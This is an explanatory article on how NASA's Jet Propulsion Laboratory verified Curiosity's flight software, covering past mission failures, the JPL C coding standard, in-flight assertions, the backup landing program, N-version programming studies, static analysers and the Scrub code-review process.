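# How NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified the Curiosity rover's flight software

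## Curiosity's flight software, the failures before it and its record on Mars

Curiosity is a 900-kilogram rover that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, built and landed on Mars in August 2012 as part of the Mars Science Laboratory (MSL) mission. Software controlled the flight from Earth, the landing and the rover's work on the surface. Flight software runs on the spacecraft rather than on the ground, and a small error in it can end a mission.

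In "Mars Code", a February 2014 article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Gerard Holzmann described how JPL had tried to keep such errors out of MSL. The article briefly covers ordinary good practice, such as clear requirements and thorough testing, and concentrates on three less common precautions. JPL wrote a short coding standard whose rules tools could check. It organised code reviews around automatic analysers. For critical parts of the software in which several activities ran at once, it used model checking, in which a tool explores every reachable state of a finite model of a program.

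Holzmann wrote as an insider, the head of JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software. According to Communications of the ACM, the laboratory dates from 2003 and exists to make mission-critical software more reliable. Earlier, at Bell Labs, he had designed two of the tools that the article recommends, the model checker Spin and the analyser Uno. His talk *Mars Code* (2012), given two months after the landing, had already covered the same material. NASA rules barred him from printing flight code, so the article's worked example uses a published algorithm. Outsiders can repeat that example but cannot check his figures for MSL against the flight code, so the main way to test his account is to compare it with other documents from JPL and NASA.

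### One computer and 120 tasks

The rover carries two main computers, the A-side and the B-side. Normally one runs everything and the other is a backup. During the nine-month cruise, the active computer steered the spacecraft. In the last minutes before landing, it released the parachute and the heat shield, then controlled the descent stage that lowered the rover to the ground. On the surface, it drives the rover, runs ten scientific instruments and manages power and radio contact. JPL has concentrated most of this work on a single computer since its Mars Pathfinder mission of 1996. Because memory was limited, JPL replaced the cruise and landing functions with software for the surface on the fifth Martian day.

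The active computer runs about 120 tasks, or threads, which are sequences of instructions that run concurrently. A real-time operating system switches the processor between them so that urgent work finishes on time. Because the tasks share memory, one can interfere with another.

A race condition is a defect that appears only when the steps of concurrent tasks interleave in a certain order. Suppose two tasks each add a file to a shared list. The first reads that the list has seven entries, but before it can write the eighth, the operating system switches to the second task. The second task also reads seven, writes its file into eighth place and updates the total. When the first task resumes, it overwrites the second task's entry. If the switch had come after the first task updated the total, both files would have survived. A test run tries only one of the 184,756 ways that two ten-step tasks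 can interleave.

Testing MSL had other limits. JPL kept a full replica of the rover on Earth and ran constant simulations, but the spacecraft was one of a kind, with many custom-built devices, and engineers could not accurately reproduce the conditions in which it would operate. The landing software would run only once, for a few minutes, with no chance to correct it afterwards.

Published counts of the program's size differ. Oh (2023), in *Space Flight Software*, a JPL presentation, put it at about 1.15 million source lines of C. Coverity (2012), which supplied one of JPL's analysers, spoke of more than two million. Counting rules may explain the gap, since some counts include comments and blank lines. Oh's figures are the more useful because they cover successive missions and separate the lines that people wrote from those that other programs generated:

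| | Spirit and Opportunity (landed 2004) | Curiosity (landed 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written lines | 270,000 | 359,792 |
| Generated lines | 35,000 | 785,754 |
| Modules | 78 | 150 |

Before the launch, NASA expected MSL to rely on more software than all earlier Mars missions combined. But generated code accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase since Spirit and Opportunity, and the hand-written part grew by only a third. Cox reported far fewer errors in generated code than in hand-written code in *MSL Code Analysis*, a presentation on NASA's independent checks of the software. The number of modules, which had been 32 on Mars Pathfinder, is perhaps a better sign than code size of what had become harder, because each new module can interact with the others.

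### What had gone wrong before

Before writing the coding standard, Holzmann's team reviewed the records of earlier space missions and sorted the root causes of their software failures. Basic coding and design errors were common, especially where programmers had used multitasking without discipline. Dynamic memory allocation was another frequent source of trouble because a program that requests memory as it runs, instead of receiving a fixed share at the start, may run out. Fault protection, the on-board software that detects trouble and puts the spacecraft into a predefined safe state, had also contributed to failures through unintended side effects. The article does not give the number of failures in each category.

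One well-documented failure involved all of them. Spirit, one of two rovers that JPL landed on Mars in January 2004, stopped communicating normally on January 21, its eighteenth sol (a Martian day, slightly longer than Earth's). Glenn Reeves, who had been the mission's flight software architect, and Tracy Neilson, who had led the work on its fault protection, reconstructed the failure in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

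Spirit stored its data in 224 megabytes of flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The file system came with a commercial operating system. For speed, it kept a second description of all the directories in the computer's working memory and rebuilt that description at every start. The flaw was that this description included entries for deleted files. Deleting a file freed its space in flash memory but left its entry in the directory, with a special code replacing the first letter of its name. The amount of working memory used therefore depended on the largest number of files that each directory had ever held.

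Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One allowed the file system to take more working memory, 256 kilobytes at a time and without limit, from a shared reserve of a little over four megabytes. The other governed what happened when the reserve ran out. The file operation should simply have failed. Instead, the system silently suspended the task that had requested the memory. After the rover had created a large number of new files on sol 18, a cycle began:

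1. A task tried to create a file, found no memory and stopped.
2. A health monitor detected the suspended task and restarted the computer.
3. During the restart, the file system rebuilt its description of the directories, deleted files included, and used up the memory again.
4. The next attempt to create a file suspended another task.

The suspended task still held a lock on the file system, and other tasks waited for that lock indefinitely, including the one that should have shut the computer down each afternoon. Spirit stayed on through the night, its batteries ran low, and a separate hardware safeguard disconnected them before dawn on sol 21.

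That day the team regained control with a command that the hardware could process without the flight software. The command made the computer start in "crippled mode", which used a small, empty file system in working memory instead of the one in flash. Over the next 11 sols the engineers recovered data, deleted old files and reformatted the flash memory, and normal science resumed on sol 33. Reeves and Neilson wrote that JPL might well have lost the mission without crippled mode, an idea from Mars Pathfinder.

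JPL had tested Spirit extensively, but its rehearsals of surface operations produced fewer files than the real mission did. Reeves and Neilson doubted that anything except a rehearsal of more than 11 sols would have exposed the fault, and the schedule had no room for one. Data from one rehearsal did show free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed them until after the failure. Some programmers knew that the file system could take extra memory and planned to investigate, but they never finished, in a project that went from concept to launch in three years. JPL had a rule against requesting memory after start-up, but enforced it only for its own code and not for the commercial library.

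Accounts of the cause differ. Reeves and Neilson blamed a design error in the file system, while NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004) attributed the failure to the settings. Groce, Havelund, Holzmann and colleagues argued in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability* that it was not strictly a bug, because the file system and the rest of the flight software each behaved as described, but limited testing had left their combined behaviour poorly understood. If so, a reviewer who compared either part with its description would have found nothing wrong. JPL's engineers concluded that commercial flash file systems were not ideal for critical missions, and the Laboratory for Reliable Software wrote a replacement that received a fixed amount of memory at the start. MSL used a version of it.

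### Curiosity's record

The landing succeeded. The main computer completed the whole sequence, and the simplified landing program on standby on the backup computer was not needed.

The most serious fault came six months later. On February 27, 2013, the rover sent current status information but no recorded data, and did not enter its daily sleep mode. At about 2:30 a.m. Pacific time the next day, controllers switched from the A-side computer to the B-side, which put the rover into safe mode, a state of minimal activity. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) attributed the trouble to a "glitch in flash memory".

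JPL later gave a more alarming account in *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, an entry in its record of lessons learned. A single flash chip had begun to produce errors when the computer erased it. Several software tasks then hung, and the computer could not turn itself off to let the batteries recharge. A watchdog timer counts down and reboots the computer unless working software keeps resetting it, but the resets continued even though tasks had hung. The rover could have run out of power and stopped responding to commands within three to six days. Controllers prevented this by bypassing the flight software and ordering the swap within 16 hours of the first error message.

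The broken chip was a hardware fault, but according to the entry, errors in the flight software made it worse. The swap did not remove those errors, because the B-side ran the same software and used the same kind of flash memory. JPL had 35 days before the Sun would come between Earth and Mars and cut off commands for 25 sols. Curiosity left safe mode on March 2. *Curiosity rover's recovery moving forward* (2013), a NASA status report, announced two software patches, one for memory allocation and one for the procedures that put the rover into a safe state. Engineers later isolated the faulty memory, restored the A-side with half its file storage and added a timer that limits how long a computer can stay on.

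On November 7, 2013, the rover's software rebooted unexpectedly while the rover was sending data to an orbiter, about four and a half hours after the team had temporarily loaded new flight software (JPL, *Curiosity Performs Warm Reset*, 2013).

*Six Years and 184 Tickets*, a history of the software up to October 2022 by Holloway, Denison and colleagues, lists further problems. One anomaly led to a patch in October 2014. Another, in 2016, involved the file system, and JPL did not install a correction until June 2020. That patch also addressed an issue that had appeared on a different spacecraft with some of the same code. Errors in MSL's software can matter beyond Curiosity because other missions reuse the code. *Evaluating Flight Software Effort Estimation and Reusability Approaches for Planetary Exploration* (Mikaelian, Manglapus and Tuszynski, 2025) reported that Perseverance, JPL's next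 Mars rover, reused unchanged 87% of the cruise and landing software and 56% of the surface software.

The B-side's main problem was hardware. In 2018 it stopped storing science data and its own event records, and the team returned to the A-side, as Research & Development World reported. JPL later concluded that the B-side's flash memory was unusable. *R-Hope* (Peper, Byrne and Holloway, 2021) describes how engineers rewrote the software so that its files and settings would fit into another chip with 1.5% of the capacity. Since December 2020, that version has let the B-side serve as a "lifeboat", a computer that can take over if the A-side fails.

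By October 2022 Curiosity's flight software had received six full upgrades and three permanent patches. It had also received 13 temporary patches, which JPL had applied more than 57,000 times in total because they disappear when the computer shuts down. Some updates repaired faults, while others added abilities or reduced wear on the wheels. Updates can also be risky. The Viking 1 mission ended when a patch overwrote software that the lander needed to communicate with Earth. Another full release for Curiosity, with 56 bug fixes and 53 new features, passed its final review in September 2022, and JPL planned to install it in early 2023. The rover was apparently still working in 2026, when JPL headlines reported that it had found a field of honeycomb textures.

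In "Mars Code", Holzmann wrote that the spacecraft performed "flawlessly" in delivering Curiosity to the surface, and NASA's statements about the landing give no reason to doubt this. He also called the performance of the flight software to date "nearly flawless". By the time the article appeared, software errors had helped to bring the rover within days of losing power, and it had rebooted unexpectedly during an update. The article mentions neither event. "Nearly flawless" is defensible if the test is whether software ended the mission or did lasting damage. But it overstates how well the fault protection worked, because that protection failed when a single memory chip broke in February 2013, and people on Earth had to save the rover.

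## The coding standard, assertions in flight and the backup landing program

JPL used its review of past failures to write rules for C, the language of MSL's flight software. According to Holzmann, each rule had to relate to a risk that earlier missions had run into, and a tool had to be able to check whether code followed it. The standard left out layout rules, such as where to put curly brackets, because programmers can reformat code automatically to suit their taste.

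### Six levels and 31 rules

The *Institutional Coding Standard for the C Programming Language*, which JPL (2009) released in an edited public version, has six levels of compliance. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level of compliance | Purpose | Rules added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying within the definition of C | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Predictable execution | 10 | 12 |
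| 3 | Defensive coding | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | Code clarity | 12 | 31 |
| 5 | Remaining MISRA C requirements | 73 | 104 |
| 6 | Remaining MISRA C recommendations | 16 | 120 |

JPL aimed for level 4 in all of MSL's flight software, so the programmers had 31 rules to follow. It reserved the two highest levels for safety-critical software and for spacecraft that carry people. The rules for those two levels come from MISRA C, a set first published in 1998 for software in cars. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) explains that C leaves hundreds of behaviours incompletely defined. Industries that write critical programs in C therefore restrict themselves to a safer part of the language. MISRA C is the most widely used definition of that part, and it strongly influenced JPL's standard.

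Holzmann had already argued for brevity in his *Power of Ten* (2006), a list of ten rules for safety-critical code. He wrote that most coding guidelines had well over 100 rules, that tools could rarely check them thoroughly and that they had little effect on what programmers did. The JPL standard lists 13 earlier rule sets. Six had 100 rules or more, including 132 for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter (2002) and 154 for the Joint Strike Fighter aircraft (2005), but others were short, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 22 rules (1995). JPL claimed that its standard added coverage of multithreaded software, which neither MISRA C nor the *Power of Ten* addressed.

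MSL had 82 coding rules of its own in 2006, and the first draft of the new standard dates from April 2008. Holzmann does not say when the project changed over or how much of its code was older. The standard is more lenient with older code because rewriting it takes more effort than following the rules from the start.

All ten of the 2006 rules have counterparts in the standard, though some are looser. The *Power of Ten* banned function pointers, for example, while the standard only advises against those that can change as the program runs.

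### What the rules prevent

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can warn about code that is legal but suspicious. JPL required programmers to turn on every compiler warning, run a static analyser as well, and change the code until neither tool gave any warnings. This applied even to false warnings. According to the standard, many programmers had dismissed a warning as false and learned much later that it was right.

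Loops need a limit because one that never ends can freeze a task. The following code adds up the sizes of the files in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next:

```c
n = head;
while (n != NULL) {
    total += n->size;
    n = n->next;
}
```

If corrupted memory makes the last entry point back to the first, the loop runs forever. A compliant version counts its steps:

```c
n = head;
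for (i = 0; (i < MAX_FILES) && (n != NULL); i++) {
    total += n->size;
    n = n->next;
}
if (!c_assert(n == NULL)) {
    return ERROR;
}
```

The last part contains an assertion, a condition that should always be true, which the program tests as it runs. If entries remain after `MAX_FILES` steps, the assertion fails and the function reports an error. A tool can prove that the loop ends because `i` starts at zero, increases by one each time, and isn't changed in the loop body.

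No tool can decide for every program whether its loops end, so JPL made programmers responsible for writing loops that a tool can check. Under the *Power of Ten*, a loop breaks the rule if a tool cannot prove its limit, even if the loop is safe. The JPL standard does allow each task one endless loop that waits for requests, provided the programmer labels it.

Recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, can also continue indefinitely, with each call taking up more working memory. With recursion banned, a tool can follow every chain of calls and calculate the most memory they will need. The standard also bars programs from requesting more memory after start-up, which prevents many errors, such as using memory that the program has already released. Together, the two rules make it possible to prove that a program will stay within a fixed limit on memory, which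 Spirit's file system lacked.

Tasks should communicate by sending messages, and each piece of shared data should have one owner, the only task that may change it. Two tasks then couldn't overwrite each other's entries in a shared list of files, because only the owner would write to the list, and it would handle requests one at a time. A tool can then look for writes by other tasks instead of considering every order in which the tasks' steps could run.

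JPL also banned using delays to coordinate tasks. A programmer who makes one task wait half a second for another to finish is guessing how long the work will take, and wrong guesses had endangered spacecraft. A tool can find every delay in the code, but a person may have to judge what each one is for.

Many C functions return a value that shows whether they succeeded. The code that calls them must use that value or state explicitly that it does not matter. This lets a tool find every result a programmer has forgotten, although the tool cannot check whether the code responds sensibly to a failure.

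Pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, make it hard to trace which data a program is changing. The standard advises against following more than two pointers in a row to reach an object. With a function pointer, the function that will run depends on an address that may change, so a tool may be unable to prove that the program has no recursion.

### Exceptions and checks

Nine of the 31 rules in the JPL standard use "should" instead of "shall", although Holzmann's article gives the impression that all 31 are firm requirements. Programmers may depart from those nine if they justify each departure. Six of them are at level 4, where they make up half the rules. The nine also include the rules on message passing and on single owners for shared data, even though Holzmann's team had found that undisciplined multitasking was a common cause of failure.

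Exceptions to the other 22 rules are harder to get. A project must submit a written waiver request with substantial evidence, and software experts from elsewhere in JPL, not the project's own managers, decide whether to approve it. Holzmann does not report how many waivers MSL received.

He wrote that JPL had worked with the suppliers of its analysers to develop automatic checks for "the majority of the rules", and that tools could therefore verify compliance with "all risk-based rules" on every build. Since he described every rule as risk-based, the second claim does not follow from the first. The standard, however, limits "shall" rules to checkable cases only as far as possible, and says that automatic checks cannot easily assess code clarity. It presents the rules at level 4 mainly as examples of safe practice. One of them, a limit of one statement per line, is hard to distinguish from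 a style rule. Tools probably checked most of the 31 rules, and people had to check the rest.

Starting with MSL, JPL also required everyone who wrote or maintained spacecraft software to pass an exam. The course leading up to the exam explained the reason for each rule and taught defensive coding, which may have helped developers follow the rules that tools could not check.

It is uncertain how much coding standards reduce errors. Boogerd and Moonen of Delft University of Technology and Simula Research Laboratory wrote that there was little empirical evidence that such standards prevent faults. They compared violations of MISRA C's 2004 edition with faults in industrial software and found that violations of only ten rules were significant predictors of where the faults were. That supports using a short list of rules rather than a long one, but it doesn't necessarily support the rules JPL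 chose.

The standard is now optional even at JPL. According to NASA's Software Engineering Handbook, JPL's projects must name the coding standard they use, but they may adapt the institutional one, choose another or write their own. The only general restriction concerns safety-critical software. But the handbook's own minimal list for high-reliability software includes several of the same rules, such as bounded loops, no recursion and no memory allocation after initialisation, and the handbook recommends the *Power of Ten* as a resource.

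### Assertions that stayed on in flight

JPL changed how many assertions it required. The *Power of Ten* called for an average of at least two per function. Under the 2009 standard, every function of more than ten lines should have at least one. JPL later replaced this with a minimum assertion density of 2%, for the flight software as a whole and for each module. This minimum is easy to measure, but it allows a module to have functions with no assertions if others have many. A quota can also encourage pointless assertions, though the standard excludes any that a tool can prove will never fail.

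MSL reached an assertion density of 2.26%, which Holzmann called a significant improvement on earlier missions, though he didn't give their figures. He also didn't define the denominator, which varies between studies. In *How the Experience of Development Teams Relates*, for instance, Catolino, Palomba and colleagues counted assertions per thousand lines of test code. If Holzmann meant assertions per line of program code, MSL had one assertion for every 44 lines. Using Oh's line counts, that would be about 8,100 assertions in the hand-written code, or about 25,900 with generated code included.

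Holzmann cited a study of two commercial software components at Microsoft as evidence that assertions help. Because the components' developers had used assertions systematically, *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) could compare each file's assertion density with its fault density. Files with a higher assertion density had a significantly lower fault density. This is a correlation, and careful programmers may both write more assertions and make fewer mistakes. The study also found that assertions had caught a large percentage of the faults in the components' bug database, which is more direct evidence of their value. The effect may be modest elsewhere, since Kochhar and Lo noted in *Revisiting Assert Use in GitHub Projects* that an earlier analysis of C and C++ programs had found only a small reduction in bug density.

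The JPL standard's own example of an assertion contains a mistake. The code should produce "true" if the condition holds, and otherwise record the failure and produce "false". The printed version lacks parentheses around those last two steps, so in C it always produces "false", and a function that used it as recommended would always return an error. Another of the standard's 31 rules requires parentheses to make the order of evaluation explicit. Any test would have exposed the mistake, and there is no sign that it reached the rover.

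Earlier missions had switched assertions off after testing, and the standard still allowed this where speed was critical, but on MSL they all stayed on. JPL connected them to the rover's fault protection, which had more than 1,000 monitors and 39 responses (Benowitz, 2014, *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*). By default, a failed assertion put the spacecraft into a safe state so engineers could diagnose the cause before normal work resumed.

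This can stop an error before it spreads, but a badly chosen assertion can also interrupt a healthy spacecraft. During the landing, the spacecraft could not stop and wait for help, and Holzmann does not explain what a failed assertion would have done then. Assertions also don't help when a task has stopped running, because the task never reaches the next assertion. Several of Curiosity's tasks hung this way in February 2013.

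### A simplified program for the landing

Holzmann described assertions as a form of redundancy, because testing a condition that should always hold is normally unnecessary. His other example of redundant software was "second chance", the simplified landing program on MSL's backup computer.

Since Mars Pathfinder, JPL had designed its landers so that their single computer could restart during the descent. According to Tech Briefs, a magazine that describes NASA technology, this worked because those landings followed a predictable pattern. Curiosity's landing was much more dynamic, so JPL used the backup computer to run a program called Second Chance, which tracked the main program's progress. If the main computer failed, the backup would take control and continue the landing with a simpler procedure.

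A second copy of the main program would have protected the landing against a broken computer, but not against most defects in the program, because both copies would normally make the same mistake when given the same inputs. A different program might avoid that mistake. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. This is the reasoning behind N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares their results, usually by majority vote.

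Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are independent. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Many of the shared failures came from the same difficult geometrical calculations.

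Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for over half of all individual failures.

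A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

Different versions can therefore help, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. The benefit is also hard to measure for critical systems. Butler and Finelli argued in a NASA Langley Research Center paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming that the versions fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high.

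Unlike the programs in these experiments, Second Chance did not vote. Holzmann described it as a response to a failure of the main computer. A defect that crashed the main program might have triggered it, but one that produced wrong commands while the computer kept running might not. Its simplicity was an advantage even if it was not fully independent of the main program, since features JPL left out could not fail. But a wrong assumption about the descent could have affected both programs, and Holzmann does not say whether different people wrote them or how much code they shared. The main computer completed the landing, so nobody found out whether the backup would have worked.

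## Four static analysers and the Scrub code reviews

Because JPL's coding rules could not prevent every mistake, engineers also ran four static analysers on all the MSL code every night. These tools look for likely defects in source code without executing it. Developers dealt with the warnings and human reviewers' comments in a tool called Scrub.

### How static analysis works and where it fails

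The simplest analysers look for suspicious patterns in the text of a program, such as a variable that nothing uses. More powerful ones follow the paths that a program could take and track what each variable might contain along the way. Consider this fragment of C:

```c
p = NULL;
if (ready) {
    p = &buffer;
}
log_status();
if (ready) {
    p->size = 0;
}
```

The pointer `p` starts out empty, and using an empty pointer can crash a program. The two `if` statements create four possible paths. On the dangerous one, the program skips the first block, leaving `p` empty, and then runs the second. This can happen only if `ready` changes between the two tests. If it never does, a warning about this path is a false alarm. A tool could avoid the false alarm by assuming that `ready` keeps its value, but it would then miss a real defect if another task can change `ready` while `log_status` runs.

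Twenty such tests in a row create more than a million paths, and loops add more. Analysers therefore take shortcuts, such as examining one function at a time. Faster computers would not fully solve the problem. Rutar, Almazan and Foster explain in *A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java* that no tool can, even in theory, give correct results for every program, so each one has to trade false alarms against missed defects.

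A static analyser can miss a real fault and raise a false alarm within two lines of code. Rutar and colleagues describe code that first read one position past the end of an array, which always fails, and then read the array's last element, which was safe. The analyser JLint warned about only the safe line, apparently because it had not tracked the array's length correctly.

Coverity announced after the landing that JPL used its analyser to ensure that "every software defect is found and fixed before launch", which no static analyser can guarantee.

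### The four tools

JPL wanted analysers that gave few false alarms, could handle millions of lines of code and let engineers add their own checks, including checks of the coding rules. It chose three commercial products and one free tool.

**Coverity** came from a company of the same name. The company's co-founder Andy Chou said in Huffington Post's *Space Doctors* that adapting the tool for JPL took a few months, and that it examined the different paths through the code.

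**CodeSonar** came from GrammaTech, a company in Ithaca, New York. JPL already used it, but it had no rules designed for critical software. According to NASA's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011), JPL paid GrammaTech to add checks for the *Power of Ten*, and the company included them in CodeSonar's commercial version in 2008.

**Semmle** stored a program as a database that engineers could search with their own queries. This made it well suited to custom rules.

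**Uno** was Holzmann's own free analyser. It focused on three common errors: variables used before they have a value, null pointers, and nonexistent array positions. In Feinman's *NASA developer secures way to the stars* (2009), Holzmann conceded that Uno and other free tools did not "hold a candle" to the commercial ones. Uno's main advantage for JPL may have been that Holzmann worked there and could change it.

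Holzmann does not break down the warnings by tool, so outsiders cannot tell how much each tool contributed. The set of tools may have changed during development. His 2010 summary of the review process, *Support for Systematic Code Reviews with the SCRUB Tool*, names three commercial tools, Coverity, CodeSonar and Klocwork, but neither Semmle nor Uno. EEJournal's *NASA scrubbed Mars Rover code clean* lists the final four and adds a GCC compiler and a "homegrown tool".

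In 2009, Holzmann told Feinman that JPL's large missions typically produced a new software build once a week, and that running all the checkers took about 18 hours. By the time MSL flew, JPL was running the four analysers on every nightly build. Holzmann does not explain how JPL made them fast enough. Nightly runs catch mistakes while programmers still remember the code and can correct them more easily. They also leave fewer simple errors for the testers to find.

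### How little the tools overlapped

JPL used four analysers instead of one because, in Holzmann's words, there was "surprisingly little overlap" in what they reported. He published no figures for this, and his 2010 summary only repeats the claim, so it is not independent support. NASA's separate checks of the MSL code lend the claim some support, since each of two techniques revealed issues that the other could not.

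Rutar and colleagues did publish figures, though for Java. They applied five tools to five programs of between about 8,000 and 55,000 statements. One tool, Bandera, could not analyse any of the programs because they relied on Java's standard library. The other four produced very different numbers of warnings, even about the same kinds of error:

| Kind of warning | ESC/Java | FindBugs | JLint | PMD |
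|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems between concurrent tasks | 126 | 122 | 8,883 | 0 |
| Use of an empty pointer | 9,120 | 18 | 449 | 0 |
| Array position out of bounds | 1,810 | 0 | 264 | 0 |

Some of the differences had little to do with the programs being checked. JLint sometimes reported the same potential problem several hundred times. ESC/Java relies on programmers to mark which values can never be null, and without those notes it often treated values as possibly null. But the tools also reported errors in different places, as ESC/Java and JLint often did with null pointers.

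The tools also differed in which parts of a program they flagged most. Rutar and colleagues compared how many warnings three of the tools gave each class, a unit of Java code. The correlation was 0.15 for JLint and PMD, 0.31 for FindBugs and PMD, and 0.33 for JLint and FindBugs, on a scale where 1 means the counts rise and fall exactly together. Even at 0.33, one tool's counts account for only about a ninth of the variation in the other's.

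This makes Holzmann's claim plausible, but it does not prove that four analysers find many more defects than one. Tools' warnings will also overlap very little if their false alarms fall in different places. Settling the matter would require separating the real defects from the false alarms and measuring the overlap among the real ones. Rutar and colleagues checked only several dozen warnings by hand, and Holzmann reports no such comparison for MSL. The Java study also mixed tools that worked in very different ways. Rutar and colleagues expected their findings to apply to C as well, but did not test this.

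"A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java" proposed a "meta-tool" that would collect all the warnings and rank the code by how many tools flagged it. In the paper's tests, one class was in the top ten of the combined rankings, although it ranked only 13th for JLint and 30th for PMD. Scrub also collected warnings from several tools, but it was mainly meant to ensure that somebody answered each one.

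### A Scrub review from start to finish

In a traditional code review, experts go through a program together while its author explains it. Holzmann wrote that this works well for small amounts of code, but that reviewers find far fewer flaws once a session covers more than a few hundred lines. A case study described by CMCrossroads recommended reviewing up to 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400. It also recommended stopping within an hour and reading fewer than 500 lines in that time. Reviewers given more code must either continue after losing concentration or read too fast to notice much. According to the study, reviewers who read more than 1,000 lines an hour are probably not really looking at the code.

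At 400 lines a session, a single review of MSL's hand-written code alone would have taken about 900 sessions, or nearly two years at two sessions every working day.

Holzmann's solution was to leave routine checks to the analysers and let people concentrate on the design, which they judge better. Scrub, short for Source Code Review User Browser, put both kinds of comment in one place, as Holzmann described in *SCRUB* (2010). A review of one module, a separate part of the flight software, went as follows:

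1. Scripts converted the analysers' warnings from the latest build into a common format and loaded them into Scrub.
2. Reviewers read the code on their own and added comments next to the lines concerned. This phase, including the analysers' work, took about a week.
3. The module owner, the developer responsible for that part of the software, spent about another week answering every warning and comment. "Agree" meant a promise to change the code, "disagree" meant that the code should stay as it was, and "discuss" meant that the comment was unclear.
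4. Everyone involved met once to settle the disagreements and clear up the unclear comments. The meeting could overrule the module owner.
5. The developers made the changes.

Scrub also let developers compare the quality of their modules with their colleagues'. Holzmann told Feinman that this worked well psychologically because nobody wanted to be the worst. The comparison may also have encouraged developers to get rid of warnings whether or not the warnings revealed a defect.

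### What happened to 40,000 comments

Between 2008 and 2012, JPL held 145 Scrub code reviews for MSL. They covered about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84% of these comments and reports led to code changes. Holzmann took the results from an internal JPL report that he and a colleague, R. Redberg, wrote in November 2013.

The table combines his percentages with approximate numbers calculated from them. It assumes that module owners agreed with every item they did not dispute or mark for discussion:

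| Module owner's answer | Share of items | Number of items | Changes that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 81.3% | 32,500 | Not reported |
| Disagree | 12.3% | 4,900 | 1,600 (33%) |
| Discuss | 6.4% | 2,600 | 1,500 (60%) |

An average review had about 276 items, but only about 52 needed discussion at the meeting. If each item took two minutes, discussing only those would take less than two hours, compared with more than nine for all of them. According to Holzmann, the time saved allowed JPL to review critical modules more than once.

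If every "agree" had led to a change, about 89% of the items would have resulted in changes, not 84%. The article does not explain this difference of some 2,000 items. Perhaps developers agreed to some changes but never made them, or one change made another unnecessary.

In September 2010, Tech Briefs gave a lower figure for a case study of MSL's code, in which about 75% of the reports had led to changes. The 145 reviews probably include those in the case study, and if so, the rate in the later reviews must have been above 84%. Developers may have become more willing to make changes, or JPL may have configured the analysers better, but the two figures may also measure different things.

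The comments counted in the 84% did not necessarily identify real defects, because JPL's rule against warnings applied to false alarms too, as Chou confirmed in *Mars Curiosity Rover Would Undergo a Rigorous Software Verification Process*, an interview with the magazine Computing. He told Huffington Post that JPL would rewrite code at a mere hint of something complex.

Judging by the review figures, JPL seems to have been slightly less strict in practice. The rates at which tool reports and human comments led to changes differed by less than 2%, so developers made no change after nearly 5,000 tool reports. Still, some of the roughly 25,000 tool reports that led to changes must have been false alarms, though the share is unknown.

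Rewriting correct code can be worthwhile because the new version may be easier for people to understand and for tools to analyse, and a shorter list of warnings makes new ones easier to spot. But every change can introduce an error.

Holzmann does not say how serious the problems were, and he counts a misleading variable name the same as an error that could have ended the mission. He also does not report how many defects the reviews missed, although the software errors that endangered Curiosity in February 2013 had evidently survived all of JPL's checks. Without figures from a similar project that used ordinary reviews, we cannot tell how much more Scrub found. The data show that JPL could handle 40,000 comments in an orderly way and that developers accepted most of them, but not how much safer the software became.

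### Scrub and the analysers since Curiosity

JPL continued to use Scrub after MSL. *CAE-SCRUB for Incorporating Static Analysis into Peer Reviews* (Barner, 2018) describes a version that two of JPL's engineering and quality groups maintained for the lab's projects. The groups had reworked the original because it was unsuitable for large-scale use.

Reviewers now voted on each warning with the same three answers, and the lead developer called a meeting only if necessary. The team noted false alarms and filtered them out, which is less demanding than rewriting the code until the warnings disappear. Barner also reported that the number of warnings could be overwhelming, that the tool did not rank them by severity, and that the quality of the results depended heavily on how well a project had configured its analysers.

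NASA later released Scrub to the public. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, dates the public repository to June 2021 and its latest recorded update to January 2026. NASA's *SCRUB* describes a program that runs several analysers, converts their warnings to a common format and exports them to other tools, where developers can carry out the review.

Much of NASA now also requires static analysis. The agency's Software Engineering Handbook states that project managers must use static analysers during development and testing to look for defects and security problems, among other things.

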